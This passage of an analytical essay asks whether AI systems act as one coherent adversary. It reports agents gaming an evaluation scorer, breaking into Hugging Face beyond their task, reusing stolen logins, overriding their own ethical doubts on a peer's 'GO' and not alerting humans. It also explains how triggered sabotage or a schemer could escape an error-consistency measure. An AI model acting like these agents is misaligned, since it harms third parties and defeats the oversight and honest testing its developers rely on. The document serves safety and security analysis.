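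This objection has a limit, because a saboteur needn't choose its moments at random. Suppose a model always answers 99 questions correctly and always gives the harmful answer to the hundredth, perhaps because that question mentions a particular company. It gives harmful answers as often as the 1% saboteur, but it treats each question the same way every time, so all of its error is bias and its score is 0.

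Sabotage with a trigger is therefore detectable in principle, but it can be missed in practice. If the same model also makes scattered errors 10% of the time on the other 99 questions, its overall score is 0.85, compared with 0.93 for the scattered errors alone. Somebody would have to check the questions one by one to notice the sabotage, and the test would have to include the trigger.

The trigger could also be in the examples that come before a question. In the multiple-choice tests, the 30 answers to each question came from ten sets of examples. A model that always gave the same harmful answer after one of those sets would do so in three of the 30, and would score 0.90 if it made no other errors. Hägele and colleagues treat differences between the sets as randomness, which is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but would hide this kind of consistency.

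### The argument over the word "incoherence"

Hägele and colleagues first called their measure simply "incoherence". In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (February 2026), RobertM, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected that most readers would take the word in its everyday sense. RobertM imagines a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. This model is extremely "incoherent" by the paper's definition, even though it hardly ever errs and could be a superb planner. Also by this definition, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly "coherent".

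Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model. But he said having the other model would be "a much better position to be in", because when it pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would probably differ between instances and over time. The score doesn't imply such variation, because the 1% saboteur also gets nearly all of its error from variance, and it does the same thing whenever it misbehaves.

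RobertM also thought the paper's abstract overemphasised the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, since in most of the experiments coherence rose with size or stayed the same. Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence. However, those two were the 2023 survey and the synthetic optimiser, and the third, the only one that used real language models, had mixed results. RobertM is therefore more convincing about the emphasis, but the results still fit Sohl-Dickstein's more cautious conclusion that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent.

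They also disagreed about what the synthetic experiment can show. RobertM pointed out that a small network that misses the lowest point of a mathematical bowl lacks ability and isn't misaligned in any interesting sense, so its bias is no guide to a superintelligent AI with bad intentions. Sohl-Dickstein answered that measurements on toy systems have often predicted how large models would behave, and are a better guide than thought experiments. Such measurements have predicted overall error, but inferring a much more capable model's goals from a small network's inaccurate steps on the bowl is a bigger leap.

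A more serious objection was that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, models that behave well until they see an opportunity. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a deceptive schemer "maps cleanly onto bias-dominated failures", because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. This is true of a schemer that always defects in a certain situation, if the test includes that situation. But if a schemer never defects during testing, its scheming adds nothing to the measured error. Its score then reflects only its ordinary mistakes, and could be high.

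These points stem from a disagreement about training. Hägele and colleagues argue that language models are not naturally optimisers, meaning systems that steer reliably towards a goal, and that optimisers are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems. RobertM got Claude to answer that systems that write grammatical English are also vanishingly rare, yet training produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said that this was the point, since developers have to work for every such property.

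RobertM responded that developers are already working hard to build models that pursue long tasks reliably. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this work reduces errors overall without favouring either kind. As a model's training error approaches zero, it becomes a better optimiser and also comes closer to the goal it was trained on. The answer therefore depends on which kind of failure lasts longer. Nobody has shown this for models much more capable than today's, and the long-task argument for consistency doesn't settle it either.

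Another member of the team had already conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. That reply listed two kinds of coherence the team hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript fit together. The second kind is especially important for threat models because an attack takes many steps. A model might choose a different misdeed in each run and still carry out each one skillfully.

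The team then revised both the paper and the blog post that summarised it. Sohl-Dickstein apologised and took the blame for the post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper. The post now uses "error incoherence" for the measure and calls the results "a piece of evidence" about future failures instead of "evidence". The team also changed "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". They now acknowledge in the post that the method needs tasks with well-defined right answers, which limits what it can reveal about hidden goals.

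The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still uses "incoherence" on its own, and the revised paper still says that future AIs are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues therefore want more research on badly chosen training goals.

### Are newer models more consistent?

According to the revised blog post by Hägele and colleagues, the models they tested were among the most advanced in summer 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the full measurement on the leading models of late 2026, but there are several studies of how much newer models vary between tries.

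Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted each task five times, on one benchmark for general assistants and another that simulates customer service. If a model succeeds at a task with frequency $p$, its consistency on that task is $(2p-1)^2$, which is 1 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time.

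By this measure, consistency was low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem. On the assistant benchmark, some models became steadily more consistent as the tasks got harder. This is compatible with the result about reasoning length, because the formula counts only success and failure, so a model that fails a task in five different ways gets a perfect score for consistency.

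*Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) tested models on a more open-ended task, picking out the main themes in a collection of customer comments. On a scale of variation between runs, where 0 means that the list of themes stays the same, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.62 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.71. Claude Fable 5's score rose from 0.55 with 100 comments to 0.73 with 5,000. The task has no single right list, so it is impossible to say how much of this variation was error.

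Errors can also be very consistent. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on following paths in an image and reporting a sequence of eight colours. When a model failed twice on the same image, it gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are so many possible wrong sequences that chance can't explain this. Newer models' mistakes aren't simply random, and how consistent they are depends heavily on the task.

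### From consistent errors to goals

GPT-5.4 probably repeats those colour sequences because it misreads the same crossing in the same way each time, not because it has a goal of reporting the wrong colours. A low error-incoherence score is therefore evidence of a hidden goal only if researchers can rule out simpler causes, such as a gap in the model's knowledge or a mistake in the answer key.

A high score isn't evidence that a model has no goal, either. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably but is consistently trying to win money. The measure used for the open-ended survival questions has a similar problem, because it is based on how much the text of the replies varied. A model that gave thirty different arguments against being disconnected would produce very varied text while holding a single position.

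The experiments are evidence against the view that today's models fail at hard tasks mainly because they are steadily pursuing another goal. If they were, their errors on long tasks should mostly have been consistent with one another, and often they weren't. But these were ordinary tasks, and a model with a secret aim would have had little to gain from getting a chemistry question wrong. Hägele and colleagues also believe that the training goals fitted their tasks reasonably well, so the experiments provide little evidence about models whose developers rewarded the wrong thing.

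Researchers would have to test for a persistent goal more directly. For example, if they suspected that a model was trying to avoid replacement, they could put it in situations where that aim called for different actions, such as flattering a manager, hiding a test result or doing nothing at all. If the model kept choosing the action that served the aim, it would be pursuing a consistent goal even though its behaviour looked varied. This is harder than marking multiple-choice answers because the researchers have to guess the goal first.

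## Do many AI agents act as one adversary?

Developers run thousands of copies of a model at once. Even if the model had a lasting goal of its own, the copies would be many separate opponents if each pursued that goal alone. In the scenario *AI 2027*, copies learn to work together through training. In a real case in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had found one another through a channel that nobody meant to give them.

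### Why copies might cooperate

Copies of a model share its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. One copy can therefore guess fairly well what another will do by working out what it would do itself. Copies can also exchange long messages in seconds.

Likeness may even give copies a reason to cooperate without an agreement. Suppose a copy can write up a discovery, which costs it 1 point and gives a second copy 3 points, and the second copy faces the same choice about the first. Let $q$ be the probability that they choose alike. A copy that shares can expect $3q - 1$ points, and one that keeps quiet can expect $3(1 - q)$. Sharing is better when

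$$3q - 1 > 3(1 - q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Two strangers who are as likely to differ as to agree fall short of this threshold, but copies might well exceed it. Many philosophers reject this reasoning because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so the first copy saves a point by keeping quiet whatever the second does.

AI agents with the same weights don't necessarily share the same goals. If two hospitals use copies of the same model to bid for the last ventilator in stock, the copies will compete because each is disposed to serve its own hospital.

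In the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and the 2022 essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, Eric Drexler argued that AI systems won't automatically collude, even if they are far more capable than people. Systems that collude to deceive people have to rely on one another, and developers can make that difficult by using many systems instead of a few, training them differently, giving them competing jobs and limiting what they remember or say to one another. A system then can't count on the others to back up a lie. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with feuding sociopaths suggests that they expect such arrangements to fail eventually.

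Drexler's argument is reassuring only if developers choose the conditions it describes. They may not, because running identical copies of the best available model is simpler and companies want agents that cooperate.

### Teams that do worse than one agent

Agents often cooperate badly on ordinary tasks, even when people have told them to work together. Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records from several popular systems in which agents take roles such as programmer and tester. They identified 14 kinds of failure. About a third of the failures they counted arose between agents, for example when one ignored another's advice or withheld information it needed. In one case, an agent read that a login required a phone number but still tried the email address its supervisor had given it, without mentioning the problem.

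Whether a team of AI agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate parts, a team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than one agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than one agent.

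*CooperBench* (2026), a test of teamwork in programming, gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same software and let them send each other messages. On average, the pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent given both tasks. The paired agents sent vague or badly timed messages, broke commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing.

The agents in these studies were given a common goal, so they failed mostly at coordination and execution. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may coordinate better. But newer models will probably still have more trouble with a chain of dependent steps than with tasks they can attempt separately, because a chain offers more chances for a misunderstanding. Looking for weaknesses in a computer system is largely a task that agents can attempt separately, since many agents can try different things and the first to succeed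 can tell the rest.

### How isolated agents found one another

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account of how the agents organised the attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers, from the AI research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked.

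OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, on tens of thousands of agents, each in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. The test's creators estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs because the specified weakness doesn't lead to the flag. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol.

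All the agents fetched software from one shared store, and some noticed traces of other agents' requests there. On the evening of 8 July, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 was stuck on an impossible task. It realised it could leave text in the store for others to read, and posted a request for ideas. Other agents found the request while looking for ways to cheat on their own tasks. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. PHASEONE10841 apparently didn't realise it had started this, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment.

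By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI had already received warnings. Its agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents using such a board, but the staff on call let the evaluation continue. On 4 July the agents used the software store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI paused several evaluations, and on 6 July it moved to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the old messages.

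The first new agents started on the evening of 7 July. Just over a day later, they had set up two message boards in the clean store, and the agent that founded the second didn't know about the first. OpenAI had deleted the messages, but the model still tended to look for a way to send them. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money reports that agents had also made message boards on a German wiki before the attack, and that those agents weren't working on a cybersecurity task.

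### Who gave the orders?

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841 found the board, with much more of its computing budget left. PHASEONE10841 sent this successor a file of notes. The successor wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and began to organise the other agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated part of the work. Some agents became "owners" of a project, and others recruited volunteers.

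Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a "sprawling hierarchy" in which a "new boss" assigned jobs. That makes the board seem more centralised than it was. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became busier. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work traceable to it. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but most agents on the board probably never received an order from the successor, even indirectly.

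The successor didn't start the attack on Hugging Face either. PHASEONE10841 had suggested looking for login details for the platform, and on 10 July another agent found some. Early the next morning that agent found a way into the company's systems, and others began to abandon their projects to join in. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. In total, about 700 agents participated. New coordinators emerged and gave agents separate "lanes" of work. The successor sent some assignments, but seemed to lose interest when its own theory about how Hugging Face could help reached a dead end.

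At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same time, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. All eleven agents that the investigators ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had broken into another company until Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

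The figure of over 90% covers only agents that were already using the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and even if the total was only 20,000, about 6% of them ever used it. The investigators selected transcripts of agents that had used the board, so they can't say why the others didn't. Some may have solved their tasks or run out of time before finding it.

### Why the agents joined

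Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons. The "scorer" is the program that marked the agents' answers.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
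| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment. Most seem to have joined because the attack might solve a problem they all had. Each agent wanted to pass its own task, but one agent passing didn't stop another from passing, and a trick that fooled the scorer for one would probably work for all. So they had little reason to compete, unlike the two copies bidding for a ventilator. If OpenAI had announced that only the ten best agents would pass, they might not have shared their discoveries.

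Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated to get its flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the nonexistent check. A lone agent could have made the same mistake, but the board spread it to hundreds of agents, and it led to the attack on Hugging Face.

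### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the board's research required an agent to risk its own chance of passing. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little computing budget left. They also approached agents that had already seen a flag produced by cheating. These agents called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the imaginary check to fail them.

One poisoned agent promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that it had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent wrote that its gut told it not to throw away its remaining budget, but it decided to keep its promise, though Wijk and colleagues aren't certain that it went ahead. Another agent agreed to end its run early despite having a very large budget left.

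Such choices don't require much concern for others. Suppose a poisoned agent estimates that it has a 5% chance of passing and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.05 expected passes, and the others gain 3 in total. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than a sixtieth of its own. An agent with a 50% chance of passing would have to value another's pass at more than a sixth of its own.

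The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment prepared to run a version of it, but backed out minutes before submitting its answer because it thought the risk to its task was too high. The check didn't exist, so the poisoned volunteers unknowingly gave up the chance to pass just by submitting their flags.

Explicit bargains, in which one agent helped another in return for the same favour, made up a very small part of the traffic. The investigators also didn't notice agents free-riding on the shared work, though that would have been an easy way to save effort.

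### Ignored holds and crossed messages

The agents invented rules for working together. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or announce a plan and invite a VETO. In one case, an agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, and the file disappeared. A teammate had a spare copy but wasn't supposed to restore it on its own. It looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. When the first agent returned, it thanked its teammate.

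Coordination went badly in other cases. One agent kept to a hold but saw many others violating it. Another posted a risky proposal, gave everyone about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. A third found that someone had overwritten its work despite its hold, and wondered whether they were reckless or malicious.

On 13 July an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Agents then began to sign important messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures. But one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

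Agents sometimes failed to pick up good ideas and sometimes adopted bad ones. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea, and this time others adopted it. Agents also tried to predict when their working environments would reset. One noticed a similar interval between two waves of resets and persuaded others to hurry their plans before the next wave, which didn't come when the agent expected.

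The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part, calling the activity malicious. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen login details. One agent asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to some data. Another, apparently the one that had found the Hugging Face login details, vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent obeyed.

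Messages from other agents could also overcome an agent's hesitation. An AI-assisted essay about the incident, published in the newsletter Contraptions, describes a case from OpenAI's report. An agent recognised that the attack would cause unauthorised harm, but when another agent posted "GO", it treated this as permission and proceeded.

No agent in the transcripts warned a human, and only three to six considered it. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 1% chance of raising the alarm, about twelve would be expected to do so, and the chance that none would is about six in a million. But the agents' choices weren't independent, because nearly all of them were copies of the same model. A conspiracy of 1,200 copies may therefore be less likely to leak than one of 80 people, which supports Drexler's advice to use systems with different training. Loyalty explains only part of the silence,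 since some agents thought that reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to contact anyone.

### The four properties

| Property | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal unity | High, but conditional | Every agent wanted its own pass, and the same trick could have helped them all |
| Coordination | Good at sharing discoveries, uneven at controlling actions | Useful findings reached hundreds of agents within hours, while some ignored holds or overwrote each other's work |
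| Consistency over time | High for the aim, low for the means | The agents kept trying to pass but moved from project to project |
| Execution | Strong against Hugging Face, poor at the agents' own purpose | They broke into a real company but found no general way past the scorer by 13 July |

Individual agents contributed little to this consistency over time. Most of it came from the model, whose copies kept producing similar ideas, and from the board, where agents left notes before their runs ended. One agent lost part of its memory in a reset and was puzzled to find messages it had sent. After 13 July, a later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages.

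The agents' coordination is hardest to score, because a lot of activity on the board doesn't necessarily mean they are working together effectively. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even over a long run, partly because some experiments required one agent to take a risk and others to observe the result. But they say it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

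In the experiments on ordinary teamwork, agents had a common goal and still got in one another's way. The agents on the board had the same kinds of trouble, but they could tolerate it because only one of them had to find what they were all searching for. Ignored holds and 40-second deadlines would have done much more harm to a plan that required all 700 agents to act at the same moment.

### How far can the investigation be trusted?

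OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover, and the investigators agreed with the company on seven questions. They couldn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. They couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report indicates any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, but they stand by their findings.

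They also had too much material to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have exaggerated "the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". That would be a machine version of the centralised-direction bias, and it would affect the evidence on whether the agents acted as one adversary.

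The basic counts of agents and messages are probably sound, because the investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in their collection of transcripts. The findings about reasons for joining are less certain. An AI system classified those reasons from long and often cryptic transcripts, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail.

Training may explain much of the cooperation. OpenAI's report, as quoted by CyberScoop, says the main model "was trained to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration". A researcher also told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. The incident is therefore weak evidence that copies of any model would cooperate without encouragement, but good evidence about the kind of model companies are trying to build. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that he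 was "not so surprised", since agents increasingly work together by design.

If training caused the cooperation, training might also limit it. *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to teach models to distrust instructions from other agents outside approved channels.

### A warning shot or one model run 1,200 times?

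Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or a group that one agent had created. Six months earlier, in the best-known cases of cheating, single agents had edited tests or opened answer files. Compared with that, Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI ...". Cotra thinks that by about the end of February 2027, leading agents will probably be able to secretly keep copies of themselves running inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them.

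The July agents weren't attempting anything like this. They rarely wrote about hiding from people, and they were trying to pass a test. Cotra acknowledges that they weren't trying hard to be sneaky, but thinks they easily could have been if they had wanted to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. They plausibly had the technical skill, but it is less certain that they would have acted together, because every agent gained from a trick that fooled the scorer, and it isn't obvious what each would gain from keeping a secret for months.

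*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) tells the story of three successive secret AI civilisations, the third of which took over part of OpenAI. *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) objects that neither OpenAI's report nor the investigators' report uses the word "civilisation". The word also implies more unity than is evident on a message board where, among ten thousand messages, one agent might be apologising for a false alarm.

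Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* argues the opposite, that the 1,200 agents were "one model, run 1,200 times". (There were actually two models.) Copies with the same training and similar impossible tasks tend to do similar things, which an observer may mistake for coordination. This explains why agents invented mailboxes twice and set up two boards, but not why hundreds of agents changed projects after one of them posted a discovery.

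Some invented numbers show what the messages added. Suppose an attack requires three discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. If 500 agents work alone, the chance that any of them makes all three is about 0.05%. If they share what they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and its chance is

$$\left(1 - 0.99^{500}\right)^3 \approx 0.98.$$

The benefit is smaller when the agents think alike. If the 500 copies are so similar in their thinking that they are worth only 50 independent agents, the group's chance of success falls to about 6%, which is still more than a hundred times the chance of 500 agents working alone.

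Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, considers the incident a failure of basic engineering. Khlaaf thinks talk of autonomy and intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models seem powerful. Khlaaf is right that better isolation could have prevented the attack, since the agents couldn't have organised without a shared place to write. But that doesn't rule out a conspiracy, and the agents did divide up work that nobody at OpenAI had assigned.

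The essay in Contraptions separates three claims that both sides tend to treat as one. The agents clearly made their own plans and, to some extent, created their own organisation. Nobody has shown that they invented their own final goal, because everything they did can be traced to the test they had been given. A human attacker could supply a more harmful goal, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* warns that attackers may adopt collectives of agents like this one.

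## How does the assumption change what gets defended?

A hospital chain with money for one more defence could buy a vault for its backups, software that flags unusual payments, or a second technician for Friday nights. The best choice depends partly on whether it faces one patient planner or many clumsy attackers. A small model, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows how much coordination among attackers can matter.

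### Ten parts and twenty groups

Suppose a plan has ten parts, all of which must work. Each part works with probability 0.9 and leaks, meaning that it gives the plan away, with probability 0.05. Whether a part works has no bearing on whether it leaks. If the parts also fail and leak independently of one another, the chance that the plan works unexposed is

$$0.9^{10} \times 0.95^{10} \approx 0.21.$$

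Now suppose the parts succeed or fail together, and leak together, as they might if one mind ran them all. The chance becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86.$$

No single part has become more reliable. The plan is four times as likely to work because it now has one chance to fail and one chance to leak, where before it had ten of each. Most of the gain comes from the parts working together, and less from their keeping secrets together:

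| | Parts leak separately | Parts leak together |
|---|---|---|
| Parts succeed or fail separately | 21% | 33% |
| Parts succeed or fail together | 54% | 86% |

Real groups fall somewhere between the corners of this table.

Next, imagine twenty unconnected groups, each so badly run that its plan has only a 2% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33.$$

Someone who studied only one of these groups would reasonably see little reason to worry, yet there is a one in three chance that one of them gets through. Disunity weakens each attempt, but the total risk also depends on how many attempts there are and how much harm each could do.

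Attackers acting alike can even protect the victim. Suppose twenty groups each have a 2% chance of getting in. If they act independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 33%. If they all use the same tool against the same defence, and it works for all of them or for none, that chance falls to 2%. The average number of successes is 0.4 either way, but in the second case all twenty succeed whenever one does. Acting alike therefore helps attackers whose plan needs every part to work, and hurts attackers who need only one success among many tries.

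*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) applies this to automated attacks. Worms and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) make huge numbers of attempts, but they keep trying the same thing, so their attempts against a given target typically all fail or all succeed. AI agents able to vary their methods would make the attempts independent. In the example, that would raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds from 2% to 33%, with the same number of attacks.

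### Too much on one blow, too little on the rest

A security team that thinks its opponents are more united than they are will prepare for a single decisive, hidden attack. It will buy a vault, vet its staff for a patient insider and watch for a silent intruder. These precautions are sensible, but they don't protect against other losses.

Accidents are the easiest to miss, because a threat model that lists only enemies leaves out cases like the hospital chain's own AI agent deleting the wrong folder. Uncontrolled spread is also easy to miss. A team that asks why anyone would want to attack a hospital won't prepare for malware like NotPetya, which reached most of its victims without anybody choosing them. Small attacks also add up. If fraudsters trick the chain into paying 2,000 false invoices of $5,000 each in a year, it loses $10 million, as much as it might pay in one large ransom.

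The team may also overlook that it can divide its opponents. Police can offer rewards to informers or leniency to the first member who talks, but only if they believe that somebody might accept. Breaking the links between the parts of the ten-part plan lowers its chance from 86% to 21%. To get the same result by hardening its systems, the hospital would have to cut the united group's chance of success from 90% to 22%. Deterring just one member of the divided group can also help. If he becomes so frightened that his part works only half the time, the plan's chance drops from 21% to about 12%.

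Splitting a group can backfire, however. If one organisation breaks into nine, and each can attempt the whole plan with a 21% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%, slightly higher than the original group's. After the Conti gang disappeared, some of its people carried on in Black Basta.

Defenders who underestimate how coordinated an adversary is make a different mistake. They dismiss scattered warnings as unrelated. Suppose analysts at three hospitals think there is a 1% chance that a coordinated attack is under way, and they investigate anything above 5%. One notices a strange login, another notices files being copied at night, and the third finds that a backup didn't run. Each event is three times as likely during an attack as at other times. Any one of them raises the chance to about 3%, so analysts who each look at only one event will do nothing. Together,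 the events multiply the odds by 27 and raise the chance to about 21%. OpenAI had several such signs in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

This calculation is valid only if the three events are separate pieces of evidence. If a faulty software update caused all of them, they count as one piece, and the chance is still about 3%. An analyst who tends to see central direction will count them as three.

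Some defences help whoever the opponent is. The Federation of American Scientists uses a standard formula in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and by consequence. How coordinated an opponent is falls under threat. A backup that a hospital has practised restoring reduces the consequence, whether a single planner, a disorganised group or a confused AI agent destroyed the files.

### Why most people aren't hacked every day

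Well before AI agents existed, security researchers criticized the habit of imagining a capable attacker for every target. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley asked why so little harm happens online. Estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked each year below 5%, even though 90% of people in one survey reused passwords across accounts. If a defence were only as strong as its weakest link, as security experts often say, criminals should have been robbing nearly everybody.

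Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft, blamed the threat model. It pits one user against one attacker who will search until he finds that user's weakest point. With two billion people online, there were nowhere near enough attackers for everyone to have one. Most criminals attack crowds and only care whether the whole campaign pays. In slightly simplified notation, the expected profit from attacking $N$ people is

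$$(1 - s)\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,G_i - C(N),$$

where $s$ is the chance that a bank or other company blocks the fraud, $p_i$ is the chance that person $i$ falls for the attack, $G_i$ is what the criminal would gain from that person, and $C(N)$ is the cost of the campaign. One careless user hardly affects the sum. If most people resist a particular attack, it loses money, criminals drop it, and the few who would have fallen for it escape as well.

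Their best-known example is a person who uses their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1% of people do this, and a program can find the dog's name online for 1% of people and the bank username for 1%. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people investigated. If the account holds $100 and a hundred criminals try the same attack, each can expect to make $1 from investigating a million people.

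According to *Small World*, a mathematical study of attackers who pursue the same victims, several competing attackers always extract less in total than one attacker would, and the gap widens as good victims become scarcer. Criminals who could agree to divide up the victims would therefore earn more, but they would have to trust one another.

Florêncio and Herley do not apply this reasoning to attackers who know their victim, want something other than money, or work patiently against one chosen target, as state hackers do. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, accepts that protecting against every possible attack is appropriate for systems that need very high assurance, but considers it entirely inappropriate for the mass financial crime that ordinary users face. A hospital chain needs some of both kinds of protection, because it is a tempting target for extortion and also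 receives the same mass attacks as everyone else.

### What changes when attacks are cheap

Florêncio and Herley's argument in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* depends on the cost of giving each victim individual attention. They distinguish attacks whose cost hardly rises with the number of victims from attacks that take effort for each one. The second kind was profitable only when a few victims were worth far more than the rest and the attacker could identify them.

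Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that language models remove this choice between going wide and going deep. They tested models on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company. With no human help, a model found material suitable for blackmail, including an executive's affair with a colleague. A model searching for passwords found more than 600, and over 95% of its finds were correct. A conventional tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70% correct.

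The models cost about $60 to $100 to run on the whole collection, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool. Carlini and colleagues said some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected prices to fall.

The dog's-name attack stays unprofitable even with cheap AI. Even without rivals, it brings in $100 for every million people, so investigating each person would have to cost less than a hundredth of a cent. But an AI could look for a different weakness in each person. Suppose it reads whatever it can find about each of them and gets into the accounts of one in a thousand. The average gain is then 10 cents per person, and the attack is profitable at any cost below that. Florêncio and Herley concluded that all users could be sloppy as long as they were sloppy in different ways. Those differences protect users much less against an attacker who can adapt to each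 victim.

Such an attacker, like the extortionist who tries 30 organisations, can also tolerate mistakes. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that wasn't there, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. If each part of the ten-part plan has a 10% chance of failing, the plan's chance of success falls by about 65%, even if nothing leaks.

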